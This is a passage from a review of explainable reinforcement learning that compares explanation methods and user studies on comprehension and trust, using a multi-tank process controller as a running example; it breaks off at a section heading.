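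Bekkemoen's scheme has an advantage for a plant that doesn't want to retrain a controller already in use, because it separates methods that work on a trained agent from those that don't. Of the 189 studies, 112 explain an agent after training, 61 modify the agent or its model of the environment before training, and 18 build a readable agent from the start (a few studies fall into two groups).

### How many papers tried their explanations on people

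Saulières counts 238 papers directly within explainable reinforcement learning, of which 55 (23%) included a user study. The survey also gives 55 as the number of papers that compare their explanations with those of another method. That may be a coincidence, but it could also be a copying error, so other counts are a useful check.

*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) cites two literature reviews. Wells and Bednarz found no user testing in 17 of 25 papers on reinforcement learning, which leaves 32% with some. (Bekkemoen puts the number of studies in their review at 33, so the percentage is uncertain.) The other review covered 300 papers from leading AI conferences, on explanation methods of all kinds, and found that one in five evaluated with users and one in three offered only anecdotal evidence. The shares with user testing in both reviews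 are close enough to 23% to make that figure believable. The 2025 paper's own figure of under 1% is far lower, but it comes from a collection of over 18,000 papers on explainable AI in general, filtered by their claims about human explainability, so it is a poor guide to reinforcement learning.

The average also hides large differences between types of method. Bekkemoen's tables mark whether each study tested its method on users:

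| Type of method | Papers | With a user study |
|---|---|---|
| Agent readable by design | 18 | 2 |
| Agent with built-in feature importance | 16 | 0 |
| Agent that announces its intentions or gives reasons in sentences | 9 | 4 |

The groups are small, but researchers who made an agent talk often checked whether people benefited, while those who made it readable mostly relied on its readable form instead. One of the 16 untested readable agents, by Huang and colleagues in 2020, learned if-then rules for several control tasks, including controlling the level of a tank. A process engineer might well find such rules easy to follow, but the paper reports no test of this.

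Even the 23% overstates how much is known about domain experts. Saulières urges researchers to consider domain experts, developers and lay people, but doesn't report how many of the 55 studies involved each group. Bekkemoen describes three levels of evaluation, which Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed in 2017. The cheapest uses only calculations, such as how often a surrogate matches the original agent. The next uses people on simplified tasks, such as online workers judging an agent in a game. The most accurate and most expensive has the intended users do the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses. A paper at either of the last two levels would count as having a user study, even if it tested no domain experts.

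Dorsch and Moll (2025) reviewed work from 2017 to 2025, focusing on evaluation with people, and found that researchers rarely measured whether explanations improved the quality of decisions. For a plant operator, better decisions would be the main reason to have an explanation.

A paper without a user study may describe a method that somebody else has tested. For several kinds of question, Bekkemoen recommends a 2019 paper by Juozapaitis and colleagues, who used reward decomposition to compare actions. The table marks no user study for that paper, but Anderson and colleagues tested reward decomposition on people the same year. The share of methods tested on people could therefore be higher than the share of papers that include a user study.

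### From an operator's question to a method

Bekkemoen takes six types of question from earlier research on explanation: how the agent works, what it did or will do, why, why not, what if, and how to get it to do something else. The table below puts them in the tank operator's words and adds two that matter for an inverse response. The matches mostly follow Bekkemoen's recommendations. The numbers are paper counts from Saulières's survey, given where it has a corresponding group.

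| Operator's question | Methods that could answer it | Do several compete? |
|---|---|---|
| How does the controller behave in general? | Policy readable by design (54), surrogate policy (34), policy summary (29) | Yes, more than anywhere else |
| What will it do next? | Announcement of intended behaviour, graph of typical states and the moves between them (9) | Yes |
| Why is pump 1 slowing down? | Feature importance (54), reward decomposition (8), surrogate decision tree (17) | Yes, but they answer different parts of the question |
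| Why not speed it up instead? | Reward decomposition for both actions (8), comparison of the states each would lead to (4), surrogate decision tree (17) | Yes |
| What would it do if Tank 3 were empty? | Surrogate decision tree (17), causal model (5) | Yes |
| What would have to change for it to leave pump 1 alone? | Counterfactual state (5), surrogate decision tree (17) | Yes |
| What would the water have done at other voltages? | Counterfactual sequence (6) | Only variants of one idea |
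| Is this dip necessary, or is the policy bad? | No single type | No |

Operators would not have to choose between all of the available methods. Thirteen works explain actions with Shapley-based scores, using several different approximations, but in a control room they could all produce the same bar chart, so the choice between them falls to the engineer who builds the display. Operators have to choose between types of explanation, such as importance scores and reward decomposition.

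The number of papers on a method is a bad guide to that choice. Bekkemoen points out that feature importance, surrogates and readable agents can't answer a "why" question about long-term consequences, which is the kind an operator has when watching the level in Tank 1 fall. Saulières counts 142 works in these three groups and 8 that use reward decomposition, so someone who picked the most popular approach would probably get an explanation that doesn't answer the operator's question.

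No single type of method answers the question in the last row. A useful answer would have to combine a forecast of the recovery with evidence that the alternatives are worse, and perhaps a comparison with a conventional controller. Such combinations are uncommon. Saulières identifies four works that explain an action by both its inputs and its expected outcomes, not counting those already listed under one of the two. Six of the eight papers on reward decomposition combine it with another method. Kim and colleagues' complaint about isolated coverage therefore holds for most of the literature.

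### Benchmarks and toolkits

A benchmark could narrow the choice by testing methods under the same conditions. Xiong and colleagues published one for feature importance in 2024, with environments, ready-made implementations, and measures that include fidelity, stability and computing time. The engineer building the tank display could use such a benchmark to pick a way of calculating importance scores. It wouldn't help an operator decide whether importance scores are the right thing to look at, because it covers no other type of explanation.

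Comparisons across types of explanation are rarer. In 2019, Pocius and colleagues proposed three tasks in the strategy game StarCraft II for assessing explanation methods. In 2024, Pierson and colleagues ran a user study on four ways to explain a policy: HIGHLIGHTS replays, the same replays with saliency maps, graphs that summarise the agent's behaviour, and graphs combined with saliency maps. Their study is closer to what an operator would need, but all four options explain the policy as a whole, so the results can't show which method suits a question about one action.

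Toolkits put several methods on one screen. Saulières lists five visual interfaces, including Mishra and colleagues' PolicyExplainer from 2021, which has eight tools. A user can look up how often the agent takes each action, follow a run, or ask "why?", "why not?" and "when?". PolicyExplainer needs readable inputs, which the tank controller has, but its answers to these three questions are based on features of the state and leave out the recovery.

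The other four interfaces are for experts who want to debug an agent. Bekkemoen warns that visual analytics systems use many technical terms and require expertise in reinforcement learning, so "expert" again means someone who knows the model. A process engineer would have to learn these terms before using such a system.

Anyone who wants to try methods outside these interfaces has to gather the code. Qing and colleagues help by maintaining a categorised list of open-source projects. Of the 18 papers on readable agents in Bekkemoen's table, eight have published code, each in a separate repository. Installing and comparing even three or four of them would require a programmer.

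Saulières wants researchers to supply a dedicated, intuitive interface with each new method, and considers the interface as important as the method itself. This would make individual methods easier to use, but could leave the operator with a different screen for every method and no help in choosing one. An earlier proposal for a shared toolbox, which Saulières credits to Vouros, fits the operator's problem better, provided that the operator can start from a question rather than the name of a technique. Kim and colleagues' system, in which a language model picks the method, is one attempt at this.

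### Whether the number of methods confuses users

The reviewers counted papers and did not observe users, so they do not show that a long, badly indexed list confuses people, though it easily could. Bekkemoen comes closest to direct support by remarking that it is hard to know how methods compare and which to use. This judgement deserves some weight because Bekkemoen had read 189 studies, but it concerns researchers comparing new methods, and Bekkemoen blames the lack of standardised user studies, not the users' understanding. Neither Bekkemoen's discussion of evaluation nor Saulières's discussion of comparisons between methods describes a study in which researchers watched people choose a method for a question of their own.

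In practice, operators may never choose which type of explanation they get. A plant would more likely have one or two types, selected by the developer or vendor. An operator could then have a clear question and still get no answer, because someone else had picked a method that answers a different one. This would look much like poor comprehension. For example, a chart of importance scores doesn't show whether Tank 1 will recover, so an operator who can't tell from the chart hasn't misread it. Researchers who showed operators only that chart could easily blame them for the developer's choice. To avoid this, the researchers would need to include a group who see an explanation that does contain the answer.

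## Experiments on whether lay people understand an agent better

To find out whether people misread an explanation or the explanation lacked the answer, researchers have to ask questions with known answers and check what the explanation contained. In seven experiments from 2019 to 2025, researchers asked such questions of a little over 600 lay participants, who watched agents act in simple games and mazes. Some explanations clearly improved participants' answers, but others left them close to guessing, and participants often couldn't tell which explanations had helped.

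### Measures with right answers

Most researchers ask participants to predict the agent's next action. For the tanks, an operator might see the six readings and predict whether pump 1 will speed up or slow down, and researchers could check the prediction by running the policy. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) lists several weaknesses of this measure. People may guess correctly without understanding the agent. The task is awkward when the actions are continuous, as pump voltages are. One action also reveals little about a plan that takes hundreds of steps. And the explanation has to leave out the agent's next action, which an operator might want to see, because including it would reveal the answer.

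Researchers can also ask participants to describe the agent's strategy, either in their own words or by picking the objects that matter most to the agent's decisions. Free descriptions are scored against a list of correct points. They can reveal subtle insights and misunderstandings, but scoring them takes judgement.

Participants can also look for the cause of a failure, such as a partly blocked valve that led to a badly controlled run. Engineers do something similar after an accident. If the researchers caused the failure themselves, they know the right answer.

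In goal identification, researchers train several agents in the same environment with different reward functions, then ask people which goal an agent is pursuing. One tank controller's reward might depend only on Tank 1, and another's mostly on moving the pumps gently. The researchers know the correct answer because they wrote the reward functions, but they have to train an agent for each one. Gyevnar and Towers would also like to test whether people can identify an agent's next sub-goal, such as filling Tank 3 first, but they know of no objective way to establish what that sub-goal is.

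Gyevnar and Towers argue that researchers rely too heavily on self-reports, in which participants rate their own understanding, confidence or satisfaction. Because an explanation has a purpose and an audience, they want researchers to measure whether it changes what that audience does, and to keep ratings as a supplement. They add that ratings may depend on the wording of each question and on who answers, which makes results hard to reproduce.

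The argument is sound but limited, because a task with a right answer is a substitute for real work. An engineer could correctly identify a controller's goal and still make a bad decision about whether to override it.

### Two early experiments with strategy games

For *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson and colleagues tested 124 students in laboratory sessions of up to two hours. None studied computer science or had taken a course on AI, though about half were studying engineering. They watched an agent that had to attack one of four objects on each map, gaining points for damaging enemies and losing them for damaging friends. After each attack, one group saw only the result. A second group also saw saliency maps, a third also saw bars showing the agent's predicted score for each type of reward, and a fourth saw the result with both explanations. Finally, all the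 students described how the agent made its decisions.

Only the group with both types of explanation gave significantly better descriptions than the group with neither. Each type may still have helped on its own. When the researchers compared everyone who had seen reward bars with everyone who hadn't, the bars made a significant difference (p = 0.012; a gap at least this large would arise about 1.2% of the time if the bars had no effect). The same comparison for saliency maps was not significant (p = 0.086).

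The two types of explanation also helped people notice different things. All eight participants who spotted a flaw in the agent's estimates had seen reward bars. The agent predicted large penalties for damaging friendly units even when it was attacking enemies. It had learned these values while still making random exploratory moves, some of which hit friendly units, and the values remained after it stopped exploring. Ten of the 15 people who noticed that the agent behaved differently when close to dying had seen saliency maps.

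Participants also predicted 14 of the agent's choices, each before seeing the explanation for it, so they had to apply what they had learned from earlier choices. Their accuracy varied so much between situations that no type of explanation was best overall. In two situations the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, and every group did worse than random guessing. In three others, participants with both explanations did worst and those with none did best. People without explanations could use a simple rule that happened to be right, such as "it attacks the weakest enemy".

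The group that gave the best descriptions was also overloaded. The extra time its members took was more than the sum of the extra time for saliency maps and the extra time for reward bars. They ran out of time on 17 decisions, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2020) gave people much less to look at. It used a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II, in which the agent had four actions. A person first drew a graph of causes and effects in the game. For instance, supply depots allow a larger army, which destroys more of the enemy's units and buildings. Software then learned the strength of each link from the agent's training data. A participant who asked why the agent hadn't built barracks was told that the agent needed more supply depots to destroy more units and buildings.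 For long chains of causes, the software gave only the beginning and the end.

The 120 participants, recruited online, watched five clips and could ask "why" or "why not" about the agent's actions. They then predicted what it would do next in eight new clips. A correct prediction scored 2 points, "I don't know" scored 1 and a wrong prediction scored 0, so someone who always answered "I don't know" would score 8 out of 16.

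Participants without explanations averaged 8.53, and those told only which variables an action was likely to increase averaged 8.97. Participants given causal explanations averaged 10.90, significantly more than both other groups. The gain over no explanation amounts to slightly more than one extra correct prediction out of eight. A more detailed version of the causal explanations averaged 10.20, which was not significantly different from either no explanation or the shorter version.

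Participants found the short causal explanations more satisfying, complete and sufficiently detailed than the statements about variables. But they didn't rate their own understanding significantly higher, even though their predictions were better. They also didn't trust the agent significantly more, whether rated on confidence, predictability, reliability or safety. Madumal and colleagues had expected better understanding to promote trust. They suggest that trust may need longer interaction, or that their agent "is simply not a trustworthy Starcraft II player", in which case participants were right not to trust it more.

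A process engineer could easily draw such a graph for the tanks, but the voltages would be an obstacle because the method can't handle continuous actions accurately. Madumal and colleagues checked their causal models by using them to predict agents' actions. The models were right more than 90% of the time in StarCraft, but about 57% of the time for a walking robot with continuous actions.

### Sentences, heatmaps and decision trees

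In *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022) also found that explanations written as sentences improved people's predictions. Their agent had to reach a green square in a small room that contained coloured shapes, and participants weren't told which of the shapes were dangerous. They predicted whether the agent would go up or down, then saw the answer. Three of the four groups also saw an explanation.

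To generate the sentences, the researchers trained extra models alongside the agent. Each model learned how strongly one source of reward, such as the goal or the dangerous objects, affects each position in the room. The software compared the agent's route with the alternative and generated a sentence describing the main difference. For example, the explanation might be that going down passes through regions influenced by the dangerous blue obstacles and that going up "feels safer".

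The researchers rigged the first round so that everyone guessed wrong, then counted how many people got both of the next two rounds right:

| What participants saw after each round | Both predictions correct |
|---|---|
| Correct answer and sentence | 18 of 21 |
| Correct answer and average Q-values for the two routes | 14 of 21 |
| Correct answer and heatmap of the agent's values | 12 of 19 |
| Correct answer only | 11 of 20 |

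The sentences did significantly better than the correct answer alone, but not significantly better than the Q-values and heatmaps. With groups this small, a gap of four people could easily be due to chance.

The participants' written reasons suggest why the sentences might work better. Among those who saw sentences, 71% used the kind of information in them, such as which objects were dangerous. Only 21% of those who saw heatmaps and 28% of those who saw Q-values used the kind of information they were given, and both of these groups relied heavily on what the agent had done before. Learning that "up" averages 9.84 and "down" 9.66 adds little for someone who has just watched the agent go up.

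Alabdulkarim and colleagues also tested how faithful the extra models were to the agent. A simple combination of the models predicted the agent's action 72% of the time, and more than 90% of the time in positions where the influences were strongest. So the sentences were most likely to describe the agent correctly where its decisions mattered most.

These explanations each cover one choice at a time. Even a small decision tree that explains a whole policy can be hard to use. In *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022) recruited 87 people online and excluded 36 who didn't get the practice questions right within two tries. The remaining 51 used trees with 4 to 10 leaves to predict how an agent would move through a maze.

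Some of the trees were complete, with an action at every leaf. Others were contrastive, describing how the agent differed from a policy the participant already knew. Some leaves in these trees indicated only that the agent would do the same as "Alice", a character whose simple rule participants had memorised. People often explain things by contrast, and leaving out what the listener already knows can make an explanation shorter.

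Contrastive trees never helped participants significantly in this experiment. Accuracy ranged from 72% to 92%, with no significant difference between the two types of tree. Participants were slower with contrastive trees when both trees were large, and when the contrastive tree was the larger one. Even when the contrastive tree had about half as many leaves as the complete one, they were no faster with it. They also found small complete trees easier than contrastive trees of either size. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that keeping Alice's rule in mind took too much effort.

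A plant operator who has worked with the old PID controller for ten years might not need to memorise how it behaves, so an explanation that the new controller "does the same as the old one, except after a setpoint jump" could be easier for them to understand than a complete tree.

The experiment also provides little evidence about explaining neural networks, because its policies were randomly generated rules, chosen so that small trees could reproduce them at least 99% of the time. The tree stayed on the screen while participants answered, so they only had to follow it correctly. The experiment had no group without an explanation.

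### Comparing agents and finding faults

People may understand an agent better without making better use of it. *GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) tested both understanding and use in Pacman. Its counterfactuals were altered images of the game meant to make the agent choose a different action. If Pacman takes a detour in the original image but goes straight for a pill in an altered image without the ghost, the ghost was probably the reason for the detour.

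The researchers trained three agents: one on the ordinary score, which strongly rewards eating ghosts while they are blue, one rewarded only for power pills, and one rewarded for staying alive. Participants saw five important moments for each agent and picked the objects that mattered most to its strategy. Those who saw only the moments got 0.80 of the 3 agents right on average. Adding counterfactual images made with an older technique raised this to 1.18, and the new technique raised it to 1.65, about 55% of the maximum. The new technique was significantly better than both alternatives.

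Then participants chose which of two agents should play for them, first to get the most points and then to survive the longest. The counterfactuals made no significant difference to these choices. Huber and colleagues think participants didn't know enough about Pacman to judge which strategy suited which purpose. The cautious agent survived for about 6,490 steps on average but scored only 944 points, while the ghost hunter scored 2,036 points in 708 steps. People tend to assume that an agent that survives longer scores more. A skilled Pacman player might have known otherwise and used the better understanding to make a better choice, but the experiment didn't compare skilled players with novices.

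Participants weren't more satisfied with the counterfactuals either. The researchers tested only for an increase, and their p-value of 0.996 suggests that people were less satisfied with the new counterfactuals than with none. Some complained about visual artefacts. When the researchers fed counterfactual images back to the three agents, only 46% to 59% of the images produced the intended action, so participants probably learned from some images that misrepresented the agent.

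The improvement in understanding may be smaller than it looks, because the group with the new counterfactuals may have contained a larger share of attentive people. Each group started with 30 people, but the researchers excluded anyone who never looked at a counterfactual, which could only remove people from the groups with explanations. After all exclusions, 23 people remained in the group with the new counterfactuals and all 30 remained in the group without counterfactuals.

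*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim et al., 2025) reported a larger effect when people had to find the cause of a failure. A world model is a network that predicts how the environment will change after an action. Singh and colleagues trained a second network to work backwards from an action the user would have preferred and produce an image of what the agent would have needed to see to choose it.

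Seventy participants watched an agent try to make coffee in a game world, following invented recipes with ingredients such as lava. It failed in four scenarios because the researchers had moved, blocked or removed an object. Everyone saw a video and four snapshots of each failure. In the group with explanations, each snapshot came with a picture of what the agent had expected. Participants then chose an object from one list and what had happened to it from another, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being correct.

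The results supported all four of the researchers' hypotheses. Participants with explanations found the cause in 64.9% of cases, compared with 26.5% for those without. Those with explanations were also more satisfied, reported more trust and found the task less mentally demanding. They didn't take significantly longer, despite having more to look at. The difference in finding the cause was large (27% against 3%) even in the hardest scenario, in which an object the agent didn't need was missing.

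But the test suited this type of explanation unusually well. Singh and colleagues deliberately trained their agents so narrowly that any change to the kitchen would make them fail. A picture of what the agent expected would tend to resemble the unchanged kitchen, so participants could find the fault by comparing that picture with the snapshot. If a badly trained policy failed in a normal kitchen, there might be no such difference to find. The researchers also supplied the action that the agent should have taken, which an operator facing an inverse response may not know. The higher trust isn't clearly good, because the agent had failed in every scenario.

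### Naming an agent's goal

In most of these experiments, researchers tested a method they had invented against simpler alternatives. Towers and colleagues compared four existing methods on the same task in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, although all but the saliency map came from their earlier work.

The researchers trained four agents to play Ms. Pacman. The first earned a reward for each dot it ate. The second earned rewards for eating energy pills and the ghosts that these pills temporarily make edible. The third gained half a point for every step it stayed alive, while the fourth lost half a point per step and so learned to die quickly. The researchers included this fourth goal to see whether people could recognise behaviour that makes no sense to a human player.

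The experiment had 100 participants, recruited online, who took a median of 14 minutes. In each question, participants saw a moment from the game with an explanation and chose one of the four goals. Everyone answered four questions with each type of explanation, making 400 answers per type. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

Participants did best with a video of what the agent had done in a similar situation during training, getting 53.0% of the goals right. With this video, 44 of the 100 participants got at least three of their four questions right, compared with about five expected from guessing. Their accuracy was 69.3% for the agent that went after pills and ghosts but 40.5% for the dot eater, which they often mistook for the first agent. The two are easy to confuse because an agent on its way to a pill also eats dots.

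The next best was a chart of the agent's expected rewards over the next 40 steps, with a description in words. Participants got 34.9% right, but most of the improvement over guessing came from the agent whose goal was to die. It was the only one with negative rewards, so participants could recognise it from a forecast below zero. They were right about this agent 50.5% of the time and about the other three 30% of the time on average. Someone who saw positive rewards, ruled out this agent and guessed among the other three would have been right 33% of the time.

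The survival agent earned the same half point at every step, so an accurate forecast of its rewards would be roughly level, while dots, pills and ghosts bring rewards less regularly. A reader who knew the reward functions and understood the forecast could probably have used the chart to distinguish some of these goals. Unlike an operator looking for a recovery that isn't on the chart, these participants seem to have been shown at least part of the answer and missed it.

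Participants had much less information when the explanation was only a sentence naming the agent's next action. A move to the left could serve any of the four goals, so their 28.7% accuracy isn't evidence that they misunderstood the sentence. They did better on the survival agent (46.5%), but they also chose "survive" for about a third of the other agents. Towers and colleagues suspect that people would rather believe that an agent is trying to survive or eat dots than that it is trying to die. The one-sentence explanation was also the only type for which correct answers took longer than wrong ones, perhaps because some people stopped to think about which goals the move would serve.

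Participants did worst with saliency maps, answering correctly 22.5% of the time. This is close to the 25% expected from guessing, but their mistakes followed a pattern. For each of the four agents, the most popular answer was wrong. Participants most often mistook the dot eater for the hunter of pills and ghosts, the hunter for the survivor, the survivor for the hunter, and the agent that tried to die for the dot eater.

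Towers and colleagues attribute the pattern to a mismatch between people and networks. A saliency map helps someone infer a goal only if the network relies on the same things that person considers important for that goal. A bright ghost, for example, could mean that the agent is chasing it, running away from it or trying to get caught. As with the tunnels in Breakout, the map doesn't show which, so viewers have to come up with their own explanation, and many apparently came up with the same wrong one. The pattern isn't overwhelming, though. For the agent whose goal was to die, the most popular wrong answer received 37 of about 100 responses, and the next most popular answer received 25.

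### Confidence without accuracy

Participants in the same study rated their confidence in every answer. After finishing with each type of explanation, they also rated how well it had helped them understand the agent's goal, from 1 to 5:

| What participants saw | Correct answers | Confident or very confident answers, out of 400 | Correct among those | Self-rated understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
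| Video of a similar situation | 53.0% | 271 | 57% | 3.56 |
| Chart of expected rewards | 34.9% | 180 | 37% | 3.01 |
| Sentence naming the next action | 28.7% | 220 | 28% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 188 | 24% | 3.23 |

The ratings would have been a bad way to choose between these explanations. Participants rated the sentence almost as helpful as the video, but were barely half as accurate with it. They gave the reward chart the lowest rating even though it led to the second-highest accuracy. With saliency maps, they were confident in nearly half of their answers, and fewer than a quarter of those confident answers were right.

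With the video, accuracy rose with confidence, from 31% for "unconfident" answers to 60% for "very confident" ones (excluding five "very unconfident" answers). For the reward chart and saliency maps, confidence had little connection to accuracy. With the sentence, the 48 "very confident" answers were right only 21% of the time, less often than the "unconfident" ones. It seems that people could judge how well they were doing only when the explanation gave them useful information. An operator with one type of explanation and no feedback wouldn't know whether it did.

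Self-reports can also understate what people have learned. Participants who saw causal explanations in StarCraft predicted better without rating their understanding higher, and people learned from the counterfactual images in Pacman but didn't enjoy them. In the coffee experiment, though, accuracy and satisfaction rose together, and in the room with the coloured shapes, people who described their explanation as useful were more likely to predict correctly. Ratings match performance in some experiments and not in others, so a researcher who collects only ratings can't tell whether an explanation improved understanding. This supports Gyevnar and Towers' case for measuring behaviour.

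Towers and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in their survey. Some participants wrote that the explanations or the task itself confused them. The survey had no attention checks after the initial comprehension questions, and it asked only four questions per method. The agents sometimes played badly for their own goals, which may have made those goals harder to recognise. Every group saw an explanation, so the results could only be compared with random guessing, which would score 25%. People might have done better than that from the game image alone.

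### When explanations helped

The successful explanations mostly gave people information about the question they had to answer, in terms they already knew. The sentences about dangerous objects, the causal explanations in StarCraft and the pictures of what the agent had expected all did this. The video showed people the behaviour they had to identify. Among the less successful explanations, the sentence naming the next action contained too little information, the reward forecast required some knowledge of reinforcement learning, and the saliency maps left people to guess why something was important.

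Reward information worked better in the strategy game than in Ms. Pacman, possibly for two reasons. The bars in the strategy game had labels such as "enemy fort destroyed", while the Ms. Pacman forecast showed only when rewards would come and how large they would be. The students in the strategy game experiment also had a 20-minute tutorial and several minutes for each decision. The Ms. Pacman participants typically finished their whole survey, which covered four types of explanation, in under 20 minutes. These experiments didn't vary labels and training separately, so it's unclear which helped more. The answer would matter to a plant, because training takes staff time, whereas a developer can add labels once.

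More information didn't reliably help. Students with both saliency maps and reward bars wrote the best descriptions but made some of the worst predictions, and the more detailed causal explanations were not measurably better than the short ones. Kim and colleagues' complaint about isolated coverage seems to call for an explanation that covers everything an operator might ask. Such an explanation could therefore be harder to use, unless the operator sees only the part that answers the current question.

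A high score doesn't always show understanding, because an explanation can nearly state the answer. The StarCraft experiment is the most convincing test of understanding, because participants had to predict the agent's actions in new clips. Half of the clips required them to combine causes from different earlier examples, and they did slightly worse on those. The improvement from explanations was fairly small in this experiment, so the experiments with the largest effects may be partly measuring how close the explanation came to the answer.

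### What games can't show about engineers

Several of these experiments deliberately excluded expertise. Singh and colleagues invented their coffee recipes so that common sense about coffee wouldn't help. Anderson and colleagues built their own game because real strategy games were too complex for a controlled study. Madumal and colleagues found no correlation between people's StarCraft experience and their scores, which they attribute to the changes they made to the game. These choices make it easier to isolate the effect of an explanation, but they remove the knowledge an engineer would use to interpret it.

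That knowledge could help engineers catch a false explanation, but it could also mislead them. In the strategy game, 77% of participants predicted one move incorrectly, when the agent attacked an enemy elsewhere instead of protecting a friend. They expected the agent to do what seemed sensible to them. Engineers have stronger expectations about how a plant should be run, and an inverse response can contradict those expectations.

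Experts also work under different conditions from online participants, who see an unfamiliar explanation for a few minutes and lose little if they are wrong. A process engineer could use the same display for months and learn what its patterns mean from hundreds of recoveries, so poor results after 14 minutes may be weak evidence of what people can learn. But an operator dealing with an alarm may have less time than the students who ran out of time, and a mistake could damage equipment.

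The games also leave out much of what makes the tanks hard to explain. Their agents choose from a few actions, such as "up" or "build barracks", instead of setting two voltages. Participants can see most of what matters on the screen, whereas the tank operator must account for water that will take minutes to arrive. None of the seven experiments tested whether people could tell a necessary short-term loss from a mistake. Only the Pacman counterfactual study asked participants to make a practical decision about which agent to use, and the explanations made no significant difference there.

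## Experiments on trust and teamwork with an agent

Someone who understands an agent still has to decide when to rely on it. An operator who always overrides the tank controller gets no benefit from it, and one who never overrides it leaves its mistakes uncorrected. Researchers often hope that explanations will make people trust agents more, but this only helps if the agent is reliable enough to justify it.

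### When more trust makes decisions worse

A person's trust in an agent is calibrated if they rely on it when it is right and not when it is wrong. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) traces the idea to research on industrial automation, where designers wanted to help operators decide when to rely on their tools.

In an invented example, a controller recommends either speeding up pump 1 or slowing it down, and exactly one of these is right each time. The controller is right in 70 of 100 decisions. Operators who reject a recommendation do the opposite, so rejecting it is right whenever the controller is wrong.

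| Operator | Good advice accepted (of 70) | Bad advice accepted (of 30) | Total accepted | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 70 | 30 | 100 | 70 |
| Accepts 70% at random | 49 | 21 | 70 | 58 |
| Accepts selectively | 63 | 7 | 70 | 86 |
| The selective operator, after a persuasive explanation | 70 | 20 | 90 | 80 |

The operator who accepts advice at random trusts the controller as often as it is right, but would make more right decisions by accepting all of its advice. The selective operator accepts the same amount of advice and makes 28 more right decisions than the random one. In the last row, an explanation has made the selective operator trust the controller more, and the operator makes six fewer right decisions than before.

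*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* reports that researchers have used the number of times people follow an AI's predictions to measure both calibrated trust and appropriate reliance. This count doesn't distinguish the random operator from the selective one, because it is 70 for both. A more informative test, which the paper describes as typical, is to vary how trustworthy the system is and check whether people's reliance changes with it. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) compares people's judgements with a system's performance case by case, using 15 images of skin lesions. Pump settings are harder to score case by case, because whether a setting was right depends on what the water and the controller do next.

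Asking people how much they trust a system is easier, but the answers may not match what they do. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) adjusted a classifier's reported probabilities to account for how people perceive probabilities. Lay people's decisions then followed the classifier's predictions more closely, but their reported trust did not change. Madumal and colleagues' causal explanations likewise helped people predict an agent's actions without raising their trust in it.

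Explanations could also increase trust regardless of their content. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), which argues against relying on explanations to calibrate trust, cites an experiment in which people took the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. When the AI was wrong, participants performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least. An experiment that only shows a rise in trust therefore doesn't show whether the explanation helped.

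### Higher ratings for a fragile agent

Druce, Harradon and Tittle (2021), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Increasing User Trust in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, worked with agents for Amidar, the maze game that Atrey and colleagues also used. An agent played significantly worse on average after they removed a single enemy, but viewers could still credit it with clever tactics, such as hiding until enemies had passed.

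The researchers built a display to show when an agent was in a situation it could not handle well. The display charted the error in the agent's estimates of future reward and how different the current situation was from anything in its training data. A short text explained the chart, and green or red borders showed whether the agent would still score well after small changes to the game.

Eighteen people in two groups watched three agents play, and only one group had the display. That group rated its trust at 3.32 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.60 for the other group. Druce and colleagues call this increase statistically significant in their abstract, but in their results they report p = 0.058 and call it not significant. That p-value is consistent with a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.12.

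Acceptance rose significantly, from 2.67 to 4.02. But the acceptance questions were about whether the user interface helped people understand the agent, and people who had seen little more than the game had few reasons to say yes.

Participants rated their trust only after watching all three agents, so the ratings can't show whether they trusted better agents more. They also used 36 still images to predict how the agents would perform, and those with the display did only slightly better. A display that exposes an agent's weaknesses might reasonably lower trust in it, so the higher rating may not be an improvement. The display would also be hard to use in a control room, because the researchers had to play each game to the end to calculate the error in the agent's estimates. For the tanks, that would mean waiting for the recovery before telling the operator whether to expect it.

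### Picking the safer of two agents

Shefin, Le and colleagues (2025), in *xSRL*, asked people to compare agents that actually differed in safety. Each agent had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles while an attacker sometimes forced it to take harmful actions. Unsafe agents had no protection, while safe agents had a patch, such as a second policy that took over when the risk was high.

Each participant saw one of three explanations. The first gave two numbers for selected risky moments, the agent's expected reward and its risk of breaking a safety rule. The second was a graph of the whole policy, in which each node stood for a group of similar situations and each arrow for an action. The third, xSRL, added the numbers to the graph. The researchers combined each explanation with three kinds of patch, which gave nine groups of 30 people.

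In eight of the nine groups, most people picked the patched agent as the safer one. The share who did was 80% to 90% with the graph alone, 70% to 90% with xSRL, and 40% to 93% with the numbers alone, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

People's judgements mostly followed the agents' quality, but the explanations may not be the reason, because participants had also watched videos in which the unprotected agent failed under attack and the patched agent succeeded. Every group had an explanation, so nobody knows how many people would have chosen correctly from the videos alone. Shefin and colleagues also use "trust" as a heading for tests of comprehension and faithfulness. They didn't measure how much people trusted the agents, and no participant had to rely on one.

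The comprehension questions asked what the agent would do, why, and whether it would succeed. With xSRL, participants answered 77.4% correctly for safe agents but only 60.4% for unsafe ones, which an operator most needs to understand. Scores for unsafe agents were the same when the graph was shown without the numbers. The graphs also often failed to match the agent's actions, agreeing with them 63% of the time in normal operation, 43% under attack, and about a third of the time once the agent had a patch. Participants understood the patched agents best even though the graphs matched those agents' actions least often, so they may have based their answers on the videos or the overall shape of the graph.

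### Noticing that an update has made a policy worse

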